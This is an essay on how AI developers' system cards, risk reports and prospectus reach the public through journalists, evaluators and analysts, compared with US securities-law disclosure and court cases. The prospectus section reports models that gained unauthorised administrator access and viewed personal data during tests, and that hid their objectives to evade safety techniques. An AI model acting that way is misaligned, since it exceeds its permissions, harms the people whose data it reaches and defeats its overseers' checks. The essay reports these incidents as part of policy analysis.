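# Informing the Public About AI Risk Through Expert Intermediaries

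## Disclosure to experts as a way of informing the public

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called developers here, publish long technical documents about the dangers of those models. A model might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or it might act against its developer's intentions. Few of the people who would be harmed will ever read these documents. A defender of the practice can argue that they do not need to, because journalists, academics, campaigners and outside testers read the documents and pass on what matters. US securities law relies on a similar idea, that analysts read company filings on behalf of investors who do not. An intermediary, in this sense, is a person or organization that reads a company's disclosure and either passes on what it says or acts on it for people who do not read it.

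### What developers know and what they publish

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protections work and how high the various risks are, and that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. The law has since changed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites rules in California, New York and the European Union that require private periodic reports from developers. The public does not see these reports, only what developers publish, mainly in two kinds of document.

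A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests, known dangers and safeguards. The term has broadened since 2024, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Disclosures* described system cards as accounts of how a whole AI system, often several models working together, performs a specific task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from skill at cyberattacks to the model's own apparent welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests, but outside evaluators also tested versions of the model, and their input informed the decision to launch.

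A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much catastrophic risk its released and internal models pose. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing such risks, Anthropic promises one every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether, and why, the company believes the benefits justify it. The reports must cover internal models only if Anthropic determines that they could pose certain risks well beyond those in earlier reports. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still rests largely on self-reporting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of twelve AI providers commit to disclosing their risk assessments to the public on an ongoing basis.

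OpenAI says it publishes its results to "facilitate public awareness of the state of frontier AI capabilities". How far such a document can do that depends on what lay readers, who lack the training to assess a technical disclosure, can learn from it. They can still understand some of its claims. In the summary of its September card, Anthropic states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and most adults can follow that sentence. Anthropic also judges that the model falls short of replacing the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Checking that judgment requires weighing results on RNA sequence design and the packaging of viral capsids.

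Anthropic (2026) publishes short summaries of its system cards in everyday language on its Transparency Hub. Readers can learn there, for example, that the company raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity testing. These summaries help, and they make the complaint about unreadable documents partly out of date. But a lay reader still cannot tell whether the "low" rating is right, and must go to the full card for the complete results. Shortening the card itself also has a drawback. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's shorter card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

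People who work on these documents have never fully agreed on who they are for. In comments to the NTIA, the Association for Computing Machinery wanted them to help "experts and trained members of the community" understand models, while the US Chamber of Commerce wanted something an average person could follow. A group of Berkeley researchers called long system cards incredibly important but said they were not serving users or the people whom AI systems affect. Anthropic's policy leans towards experts. The company redacts material from its risk reports before publishing them, and the policy counts a report as "significantly redacted" if it omits what "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic also says it intends outside reviewers' judgments to carry significant weight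 with the public, which in effect means relying on those reviewers as intermediaries.

### Why superior knowledge might create a duty

The law does not generally require people to tell others what they know. *Culpable Silence* (1998), an article on non-disclosure in contracts, quotes the observation that English law has been "traditionally hostile" to duties of disclosure. In *Grandon v. Merrill Lynch* (1998), a US federal appeals court quoted an earlier Supreme Court decision that the duty arises from a relation of trust between the parties. Moral arguments for a duty to disclose commonly rely on one of two conditions beyond knowing more. The first is that the other person has a decision to make and cannot make it well without the information. The philosopher David Holley argues that a salesperson must disclose what a buyer would need to judge reasonably whether to buy. The second is that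 the other person is exposed to danger. *Variation in the extent to which patient information leaflets describe potential benefits* (2025) quotes the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's code for research on people, which requires researchers to tell each participant about risks "in plain language". Maryland's highest court has held that researchers must promptly warn participants of a study's hazards, though according to *The Legal Implications of Report Back in Household Exposure Studies* no other court has recognised that duty.

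The general public is neither a buyer nor a volunteer, since someone harmed by an AI-assisted attack may never have used a chatbot. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) contrasts AI with seat belts and tobacco, where people can do a good deal to reduce their own risk. Nobody can meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society. This weakens the argument from the buyer's decision, since a warning gives a bystander little to decide, but it strengthens the argument from exposure. The report also describes how tobacco companies with privileged knowledge of a danger used public doubt to delay regulation, at the expense of public health for generations. On this reasoning, a developer owes disclosure to everyone its models endanger, customers or not, so that they can at least press for protection. This duty is moral, and the legal authorities above give it little support. The report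 adds that disclosure should take account of who is best placed to use the information, and it names journalists, academics and civil society alongside citizens. This advice concerns where to send a warning and leaves open to whom the developer owes it, so an expert can be a sensible recipient of a warning owed to somebody else.

### Kinds of intermediary

Intermediaries differ in what they can see and in what they can do about it.

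| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of the public text, such as a journalist, academic or commentator | The published document, and the model as any customer can use it | Explain, criticise, publish |
| Watchdog: an outside group that checks a company's conduct against its promises or the law | The same public material, set beside the promises and the law | Allege a breach in public, or complain to an authority |
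| Evaluator: an outside body that a developer lets test its models or read its private evidence | Unreleased models or unpublished passages, on agreed terms | Test the developer's claims, and publish within the limits of confidentiality |
| Government body, such as a regulator or a safety institute (a state body that tests advanced models) | Private reports and test access, depending on the law or on agreement | Warn the developer or the public; where it has legal powers, demand changes or impose penalties |

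Most outside assessment today belongs in the top half of the table. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, regard this work as valuable but insufficient, because public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. Private access fixes some of that, but developers usually grant it through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluator's findings. An intermediary with more access may therefore be less free to share what it learns. Anthropic's policy is meant to limit this problem. It forbids outside reviewers of the company's risk reports from disclosing confidential information but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. It also excludes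 any reviewer with a financial interest in the company.

All of these intermediaries interpret documents without the power to block publication that a financial auditor has. A company with shares on a US stock exchange cannot properly file its annual accounts without an auditor's opinion on them, so an auditor who refuses to sign stops the process, and the refusal is obvious. If nobody competent reads a system card, it looks the same on the developer's website as it would if fifty people had checked it. Anthropic's outside reviewers cannot block publication either. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The reviewers receive the report at about the time it goes to the board, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days.

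Brundage and colleagues propose that third-party auditors rigorously verify developers' safety claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither of the top two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

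### The chain of transmission

For a developer's document to protect people who never read it, five things have to happen. Together they make up the chain of transmission.

1. Reading. Someone with the right training reads the document, and reads the part that matters. Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) to skipping over parts of a 319-page card.
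2. Checking. The reader compares the developer's claims with something outside them: an independent test, an earlier promise, unpublished evidence. Without this step the intermediary only repeats the company.
3. Publishing. The reader makes the finding public, or takes it to someone who can act on it. A confidentiality agreement can stop a finding here, and so can lack of time.
4. Reaching people. The finding arrives in a form that the people at risk can follow. Mowshowitz's review of the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), assumes some familiarity with system cards and suggests that confused readers ask an AI model, with Fable among the suggestions.
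5. Action. Somebody does something that lowers the danger. Since individuals can do little about it alone, this will often mean a legislator, a regulator, a large customer or the developer itself.

According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK and US government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. In such a case, the public is protected without being told of the danger, which is still a good outcome.

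A chain of five links often fails to deliver a warning even when each link is fairly strong. Suppose, as an invented example, that each link holds with probability 0.8, given that the earlier links have held. The warning then gets through with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so about two warnings in three never arrive. For four warnings in five to get through, each link would have to hold about 96% of the time.

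A second, fully independent chain of intermediaries makes a warning more likely to reach the public. If each chain has a 0.67 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45, which leaves about a 0.55 chance that the warning gets through.

Two people who work from the same system card do not meet the condition of full independence. If the developer left a worrying test result out of the card, neither of them can pass it on, and the probability of delivery stays at zero however many people read the card. If the card covers only half of the dangers that matter, two otherwise independent readers deliver a given warning with probability 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.27. A single reader with a complete text would do better, at 0.33, and adding more readers of the incomplete text cannot raise the probability above 0.5.

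Developers withhold some details because they are dangerous. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the specifics of how someone might use a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the gaps in public disclosures may well be where the stakes are highest. An evaluator with private access is valuable because they can catch omissions that readers of the public version cannot.

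It is a question of fact whether knowledge of a danger passes from a developer's document, through intermediaries, to the people at risk or to someone who will act for them. If it does, there is still a question of whether the developer has discharged its duty, that is, done enough that nothing more is owed. A borrower who repays through a bank discharges the debt when the money reaches the lender. If the borrower instead leaves the money with a stranger who usually passes such things on, and this time it arrives, the borrower may have done what was owed or may only have been lucky.

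## US securities law: analysts read company filings for everyone else

A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Once the shares trade on an exchange, it must also file annual and quarterly reports. Congress imposed these duties in the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929. Most shareholders do not read the documents. Legal scholars noticed this almost at once, and over the next seventy years they developed a defence of disclosure that does not depend on shareholders reading them. That defence is a natural starting point for an AI developer seeking a precedent for its 200-page system card.

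### Doubts about the lay investor

William O. Douglas was a law professor at Yale when Congress passed the first act, and he later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces both acts. In his 1934 essay *Protecting the Investor*, he doubted that small investors would get much from reading the new documents themselves, because they lacked the training to use a balance sheet or were too interested in a quick profit to care about one. He still thought the documents were useful. He argued that some experts would study them wherever a share had a broad market, and that the market price would come to reflect the experts' judgment.

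Homer Kripke of New York University was more critical in *The Myth of the Informed Layman* (1973). The SEC still wrote its rules as though ordinary people read prospectuses, and Kripke thought this made prospectuses less useful to the professionals who did read them. The agency kept out profit forecasts because it feared lay readers would trust them too much, although professionals badly wanted them. By the end of the 1970s, the SEC was encouraging companies to publish forecasts. A similar trade-off between the needs of lay readers and professionals underlies Mowshowitz's complaint about OpenAI's shorter system card.

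*The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (1984), by Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman, explains how the knowledge of a few experts gets into a price that everyone pays, which neither Douglas nor Kripke had done in any detail. Some information, such as a change in interest rates, reaches nearly every trader at once. The contents of a company's filings reach mainly professionals, but they trade enough to move the price on their own. Insiders' secrets take longer to affect the price, because other traders have to guess at them from the insiders' trades or from price movements. When nobody knows the answer, the errors in traders' separate guesses may partly cancel out. The less a piece of information costs to acquire, process and verify, the more traders will have it and the faster the price will respond.

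### Who uses the disclosures

In *The Essential Role of Securities Regulation*, Goshen and Parchomovsky (2006) built a theory of the whole field on this idea. They argue that securities law exists to create an efficient market, meaning one with accurate prices and high liquidity. A market is liquid when people can buy or sell large amounts at once without moving the price much. In their account, the law pursues both aims by supporting competition among professional researchers. They consider the widespread belief that securities law exists to protect the common investor misguided.

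They divide the people in a stock market into five groups. Insiders know the company from within, although they are poor judges of their own decisions. Information traders have no inside knowledge but spend money on gathering and analysing information. This group includes fund managers, other professional investors, and analysts, who study companies and their securities to value them. Liquidity traders buy when they have savings to invest and sell when they need cash. They usually hold a broad index of shares and ignore news about individual companies. Noise traders wrongly believe that they know something valuable. Some follow rumours, while others study companies with some care but rely on magazines, websites and published research that traders have already acted on. Market makers are dealers who stand ready to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one.

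Of these, only information traders gain directly from securities law. A liquidity trader would not use a better annual report, and a noise trader would misread it or get to it late. Insiders already know what is in it, and the law leaves them worse off by forbidding them to profit from that knowledge. Everyone else benefits indirectly, through accurate prices and cheaper trading.

Goshen and Parchomovsky give several reasons to prefer that outsiders price shares, although insiders know the most and Congress could have left the job to them. Information traders compete with one another, whereas an insider has a near-monopoly. Information traders can also use what they learn about one company to judge the next. Executives, unlike outsiders, can time or alter business decisions to suit their own trades. Analysts also provide a check on management that courts do not, because a judge can recognise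 an executive who steals from the company but will seldom second-guess a merely bad decision, while an analyst can judge that decision and mark down the shares.

### From a filing to a price

Suppose a company's shares trade at $20, and a note deep in its annual report describes a defect in its main product. An analyst at an investment fund reads the note, checks it against other evidence and estimates a 10% chance that the defect will cost the company $5 a share. The expected loss is 0.10 × $5, or 50 cents, so the shares are worth $19.50.

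If the fund owns shares, it sells them. Otherwise it can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later to return to the lender. Analysts who do not trade can advise their clients to sell, which Goshen and Parchomovsky count as indirect trading. The selling pushes the price down and stops being profitable once the price reaches $19.50.

The next day a retired teacher who has never opened an annual report buys 100 shares for $1,950 instead of $2,000. If the defect proves serious, she will lose money, but she paid $50 less for taking that chance. A 1997 study by Sok Tae Kim and colleagues, cited by Goshen and Parchomovsky, found that prices absorbed the valuable content of analysts' research within five to fifteen minutes of the market's opening, long before the public saw the research.

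The lower price compensates the teacher for bearing the risk, but she still does not know about the defect. That may be enough for an investor, because she stands to lose only money, which a discount can offset. A discount would be a poor way to deal with a dangerous heater in her house, because she would want to know about the danger so she could switch the heater off.

Some people who don't read filings are worse off. Those who bought at $20 while the fund was selling overpaid by 50 cents a share, and their losses are the fund's profit. Most of them had probably not read the note either.

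### What pays for the reading

The fund needs that profit because research is expensive. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that this cost limits how accurate prices can be. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could make money from research, so nobody would pay for it, and nothing would keep prices accurate. When information is costly, prices therefore stay just inaccurate enough to make research worth paying for.

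Suppose the research into the defect cost $100,000, and the fund sold 400,000 shares short at $20 before the price moved, then bought them back at $19.50. It earned 400,000 × $0.50, or $200,000, leaving $100,000 after the cost of the research. If a rival fund did the same research and the two split the $200,000 equally, each would just cover its costs. A third fund would stay out, because its entry would cut each fund's share to about $67,000, less than the research cost.

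Small pricing errors may never be worth researching. For someone with 400,000 shares to trade, research costing $100,000 pays only if the shares are mispriced by more than 25 cents each. A share that is overpriced by 20 cents can therefore stay that way, and the teacher who buys it overpays by that amount.

Goshen and Parchomovsky explain each main branch of securities law by how it affects this business. Disclosure duties make information cheaper to gather. Rules against fraud and manipulation make it cheaper to verify, and they improve analysts' forecasts. Restrictions on insider trading protect analysts' income, because executives who could trade on the news first would take the profit and drive analysts out of the market. The table applies invented figures to the same piece of research.

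| Rules in force | Gain from trading | Cost of research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three branches | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 profit |
| No disclosure duties: the analyst has to learn of the defect from customers and former staff | $200,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 loss |
| No fraud rules: the analyst has to check every figure independently | $200,000 | $220,000 | $20,000 loss |
| No limits on insider trading: executives sell first, and the price has already fallen 30 cents | $80,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 loss |

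In the last row, the executives' own selling corrects most of the error. But the fund would lose money by researching the remaining 20 cents, so it doesn't, and the price stays at $19.70.

The theory also explains why the law has to compel disclosure after a company has sold its first shares. At that first sale, buyers can assume the worst about anything the company leaves out and offer less, so the company has a good reason to be open. Afterwards, outsiders who all know equally little trade the shares among themselves, and Goshen and Parchomovsky argue that these traders can no longer discipline a secretive management by marking down the price. The public has even less leverage over an AI developer that publishes a system card with little detail, because the people its models endanger are not buying anything and so can't respond by paying less.

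Reading a system card also doesn't usually earn the money needed to fund the work. A biologist who finds a mistake in a developer's account of weapons risk can publish the finding and may gain some reputation, but can rarely trade on it. Even in the stock market, the money for analysis does not always come from accurate research. Investment banks employ many analysts, known as sell-side analysts, and give away their reports to attract clients. This creates a conflict of interest that became notorious with Enron.

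### The case for the ordinary investor

Congress did speak of protecting ordinary people. In its report on the 1933 bill, the House of Representatives said the purpose was to protect the public with as little interference as possible to honest business. In its 1934 report, it said that an ordinary citizen "cannot personally watch the managers of all his interests" and that the law must protect his dependent position. Goshen and Parchomovsky quote both reports in a footnote, along with a federal court's remark in 1971 that the average small investor should be able to understand a prospectus. The SEC acted on that view in 1998, when it began requiring companies to write the cover page, summary and risk section of every prospectus in plain English, with short sentences, everyday words and no legal jargon.

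This evidence shows more clearly whom Congress wanted to protect than how it meant to protect them. A citizen who cannot watch the managers needs somebody else to do it, and Douglas's experts fit that description at least as well as a lay reader does. The law can exist to protect the retired teacher and rely on analysts to do so. Goshen and Parchomovsky deny that protecting her is the aim, but their account of the mechanism doesn't require them to. The plain-English rule is hard for them to explain, because professionals could manage without it.

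Counts of readers mostly support the view that analysts read company filings for everyone else. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found in the logs of the SEC's public database that investors requested the average company's annual report only about 28 times immediately after its filing. The logs miss people who read the report on the company's own website or through a commercial data service, but the true number would have to be many times larger to approach the number of shareholders in a large company.

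*Civil Liability and Mandatory Disclosure* (Fox 2009) explains that one provision of the 1934 act failed because it depended on investors reading company filings. The provision lets investors sue over a false statement in a periodic filing, but courts required each of them to prove reliance on the filing itself. The typical investor does not read filings and learns of such a statement, if at all, from a newspaper, a website or an analyst's report. Hardly anyone could sue, and lawyers came to regard the provision as useless in practice. Courts later allowed investors to sue over a false statement that had distorted the price they paid, which led to disputes about whether the press and analysts had already told the market the truth.

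When a company is selling new shares, an ordinary buyer has stronger rights. The company is liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, even if it was careful. Its directors and underwriters (the investment banks that manage the sale) are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly. The drafters of the 1933 act intended this threat to make underwriters check the company's claims for themselves. Analysts therefore start with a prospectus that a bank has examined at its own financial risk, while system cards have no underwriters to do this.

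Fox agrees with Goshen and Parchomovsky that protecting investors is not the main benefit of disclosure, and gives more weight to liquidity and better-run companies. But Fox proposes requiring an investment bank, or another firm with money and financial expertise, to certify each annual filing instead of leaving readers to check it. The certifier would pay damages if the filing proved false and the certifier had failed to investigate it.

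### Anthropic's prospectus

In November 2026, this system carried a warning about AI directly. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO) by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Anthropic had to tell buyers in its prospectus what could go wrong. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Reading Anthropic's at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours.

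Anthropic warned buyers that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the passages at length. The company says increasingly autonomous models might take harmful actions on a large scale without human involvement. Its own models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of later models. The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and the company expects that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It also warns that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the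 harm from a catastrophic accident.

Some of the disclosures concern events that have already happened. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and looked at an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also conceded that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test matching safety measures.

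These statements are hard to weigh. A company takes a legal risk if it leaves a danger out of its prospectus but very little risk if it lists an extra one, so these sections tend to grow. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the list ran from slowing revenue growth to existential risk, and that investors would find such a range difficult to assess. According to the theory of Douglas and his successors, analysts should help investors make that assessment.

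Analysts had shown little interest in the subject before the prospectus became public. Six weeks earlier, in September, Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked whether he cared if AI might bring on an apocalypse. Sarma said the question did not usually come up in meetings, and Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that attention was on revenue. Peck adds that the danger might even help the companies, because governments and businesses would have to spend more on AI to defend themselves against it. Some investors did worry about the talk of doom, but only because they feared it would prompt the White House to take a share of the company.

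The published comments after the prospectus were much the same. When the shares slipped below $83 in late November, Scott Berg of the investment bank Needham told Chittum (2026) that this was a chance to buy (*Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*). Needham forecast revenue growth of 156% in a year and set a target of $150 for the shares. Ken Mahoney, an investment manager who advised against buying, was most worried about the company's commitment to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure. By 1 December at least a dozen analysts rated the shares a buy, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Rob Oliver of Baird, who recommended buying, called Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears".

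Analysts who did discuss the dangers of AI treated them as business questions. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview from before the filing, an analyst named Rolfes described rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as models gain autonomy and could hurt investors through legal liability or tighter regulation. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, Khan (2026) counted Anthropic's safety training among the company's main competitive advantages. When Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model until January, Ygal Arounian of Wedbush expected the effect on revenue to be immaterial. None of the analysts quoted in this coverage gave a numerical probability of catastrophe. However, they write their full reports for clients, and some of those reports may go further.

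### Harm that a share price leaves out

This is reasonable given an analyst's job. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so the analyst asks how an event would affect those profits. Harm to other people matters only to the extent that it reduces them through lawsuits, fines, new regulation or lost customers. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, because the law does not make them pay a bankrupt company's remaining debts.

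Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm to the public. The expected harm is $200 billion. If the accident happened and courts ordered full compensation, the company would go bankrupt and its shareholders would lose $1 trillion. Their expected loss is therefore $10 billion, a twentieth of the expected harm, and a perfectly accurate share price would be only 1% lower because of the danger. If the victims could not prove who was responsible, and customers stayed, the danger might not lower the price at all.

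Extinction is even harder to price into a share. In *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and 'existential risks to humanity'*, a stock market newsletter published on the day of the filing, Ro (2026) argued that the risk alone was no reason to sell. Investors who sold would give up gains for nothing if no catastrophe came, and money would be a minor concern for everyone if one did.

This also removes the profit that motivates Grossman and Stiglitz's researchers to find and correct mistaken prices. An analyst might spend $100,000 on research and correctly conclude that extinction was more likely than other investors believed. Selling the shares short would pay off at extinction, when nobody would be alive to collect the profit. It could pay off sooner if other investors took fright and sold, but by Ro's reasoning they have no cause to. If Peck is right about defensive spending, worse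 news about the danger could even raise the share price.

In any case, a lower price would help only people who buy the shares, as the $50 discount helped the retired teacher. It would not help someone who owns no shares in Anthropic and dies in an attack that its models made possible.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harms to society only as possible costs to Anthropic. With the charity Oxfam, Chakravorti has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who each one harmed, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against the public's, and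 Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti thinks its reports so far describe effort rather than results.

The warning in the prospectus reached people who own no shares through the press, not through the share price. Reporters at Fortune and Axios published the passages about humanity on the day the document came out. Securities law contributed by requiring Anthropic to write the document and making it liable for any false material statement in it.

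## US courts on when press and analysts have already informed the market

A company accused of misleading investors sometimes argues that journalists or analysts had already published the truth. If this "truth on the market" defence succeeds, the company is not liable for failing to disclose those facts itself. Judges have therefore had to decide how well intermediaries must have informed the market for the defence to succeed.

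### Relying on a price

The defence grew out of *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), in which the U.S. Supreme Court made it easier for investors to sue together. Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was discussing a merger, although it had been meeting a buyer. In December 1978 its board endorsed the buyer's offer, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Fraud victims normally have to prove that they relied on the lie, and proving this for each shareholder would have made a joint suit impossible. Four of the six justices who took part allowed courts to presume that people who trade at the market price rely on that price, and so rely indirectly on any important public falsehood it reflects. They quoted a lower court, which had called the market "the unpaid agent of the investor". Justice White, in partial dissent, objected that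 many people trade because they think the price is wrong, and that Congress should decide whether to build economic theory into the law.

A company can rebut this presumption by showing that its falsehood did not affect the price. For example, the majority said, news of Basic's merger talks might have "credibly entered the market" despite the denials, and anyone who traded after that would have no connection with the fraud. The presumption and the defence both assume that professionals read public information and trade on it. If a company's lie can reach the retired teacher through the price, so can a newspaper's correction. The majority admitted some tension between this assumption and the shareholders' claim that the market had stayed wrong about Basic for 14 months, but left the question for trial.

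### Lisa and Twiggy

In 1982 Apple was preparing to sell an office computer called Lisa with a new disk drive called Twiggy. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chairman, told the Wall Street Journal that Lisa would be "phenomenally successful" in its first year. Apple's shares, which had recently traded between $11 and $30, climbed to almost $63, then fell to a little over $17 after Apple disclosed Lisa's disappointing sales. Investors sued over sixteen optimistic statements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Apple on fourteen of them and left the other two for a jury in *In re Apple Computer Securities Litigation* (Farris, 1989).

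Apple won on Lisa mainly because of press coverage. At least twenty articles had stressed the computer's risks. The computer cost $9,995, did not work easily with the IBM machines that dominated offices, and might not attract software from outside firms. The Business Week article that quoted Jobs's confidence about sales also reported that experts' estimates ran from 2,000 machines to 30,000. Many readers therefore saw Apple's optimism and the reasons to doubt it in the same article. Farris also found no evidence of bad faith behind these statements, so Apple might have won on most of them even without the press coverage.

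Farris explained the reasoning with two facts, that Apple's chairman expects a triumph and that customers are balking at the price. Investors who hear only the first will overvalue the shares, and those who hear only the second will undervalue them. If both facts reach the market with similar force, the errors cancel out and the price is about right, regardless of which fact came from Apple.

Twiggy was different because nobody outside Apple knew about its problems. A press release in November 1982 said the drive had undergone "extensive testing and design verification". But Apple's own tests had found it slow and unreliable, and two weeks earlier the division building Lisa had warned top executives that the drive's problems pointed to a delay of many months. Apple submitted sworn statements from market experts, who said everyone understands that a product announced for future sale is unfinished.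 Farris did not think these statements settled the matter. Traders may know that any new product can run into trouble without knowing that this one already has.

In 1991, the jury that heard the Twiggy claims held two former Apple officers liable and cleared Jobs and the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple Will Appeal Huge Damages in Lawsuit* (1991). Apple planned to appeal.

A developer that leaves a bad test result out of its system card creates a similar gap, even if journalists and academics have written a lot about the dangers of AI in general. Readers who know that models sometimes evade safeguards still do not know that a particular model did so last month.

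### How much coverage is enough

Farris warned other companies not to expect the same result. Investors reasonably give weight to what insiders say, so the missing facts must reach the public with enough "intensity and credibility" to offset the false picture created by the company's one-sided statements. A brief mention in a few "poorly-circulated or lightly-regarded publications" would not be enough.

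This is because such a mention moves the price too little. Suppose a company's false optimism raises its shares from $30 to $40, and a small trade newsletter then reports the problem. If so few traders see and believe the report that the price drops only to $38, the next buyer still overpays by $8.

Extensive coverage also may not show that the market was informed. Seagate, a maker of disk drives, had expanded production of an older, larger drive while its customers were moving to a smaller one. When investors sued, the company submitted more than 50 documents to show that outsiders had described its difficulties. The investors submitted documents of their own, some from the same newspapers and from equally respected analysts. Judge Walker (1992), in *In Re Seagate Technology II Securities Litigation*, declined to rule for Seagate on most of the disputed points without a trial. The documents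 showed what individual observers had believed, and those observers disagreed. Some of Seagate's own exhibits described a risky strategy that seemed to be working, while the investors alleged that it had already failed.

Walker thought share prices would be better evidence than clippings, and proposed comparing Seagate's share price with those of similar companies. The test was whether the company's silence had pushed the price consistently in one direction. Ordinary disagreement among analysts doesn't do this. Suppose four analysts value a share at $80, $90, $110 and $120. Their average of $100 may be right even though none of them is. If the company is hiding a problem that makes the share worth only $85, the average is $15 too high, and forty more analysts with the same information would not be expected to lower it.

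### Public documents that few people had read

Companies used to raise this defence mainly at or shortly before trial. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021 involving Goldman Sachs, they have often raised it earlier, when a judge decides whether investors may sue as a group. At that stage a company has to prove that its statements had no effect on the price at all. Two appeals courts ruled against companies on this point in 2025. Those rulings are not binding precedent and did not decide whether the companies had misled anyone.

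In the first case, investors alleged that Johnson & Johnson had hidden that its talc products contained asbestos. They said the truth came out in six steps, starting with a law firm's press release in September 2017 and ending with a Reuters investigation in December 2018. The company replied that this information was already public. Judge Shwartz (2025) rejected the argument, writing for a 2–1 majority in *San Diego County Employees Retirement Association v. Johnson & Johnson*. When a more credible source repeats a known fact to a larger audience, traders may learn that the fact matters. An expert who gathers and analyses scattered public material can also tell them something new.

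Reuters had done that work, drawing on thousands of pages from long trials and from a collection of documents that Johnson & Johnson had put online. The company's share price fell by nearly 10% after Reuters published. Shwartz added that a single reference in a long public trial would be too obscure for traders to understand and price.

Judge Chung dissented because the trial judge had not made the necessary findings about each disclosure, but agreed that "publicly accessible" does not mean "publicly known". The relevant documents were among many others on hard-to-navigate websites, and Johnson & Johnson offered no evidence that posting them had made their contents known.

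Shwartz also wrote that a disclosure does not correct a price if a company's denial outweighs it, and quoted an earlier judge's view that a disclosure accompanied by a denial "is no 'disclosure' at all". This was a statement of the law, and the majority did not identify any denial that had outweighed one of the six disclosures. The appeals court in New York had applied this idea in 2023, in the Goldman Sachs case, when it found that earlier news reports had been less jarring to investors because denials and softening commentary came with them. But some denials are true, and Chung asked whether a company in Johnson & Johnson's position could ever again state its side of a pending case in public.

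The second case concerned Zillow, a property website that had begun buying and reselling houses. Investors alleged that it credited its growth to better pricing models when it was raising its offers by as much as 7 or 8%. According to the trial court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion*, Bloomberg reported on 17 October 2021 that Zillow would stop buying houses for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed this the next day and blamed a backlog in renovations and a shortage of labour. Two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many of its houses for less than it had paid. Zillow then closed its house-buying business, saying it could not forecast prices accurately.

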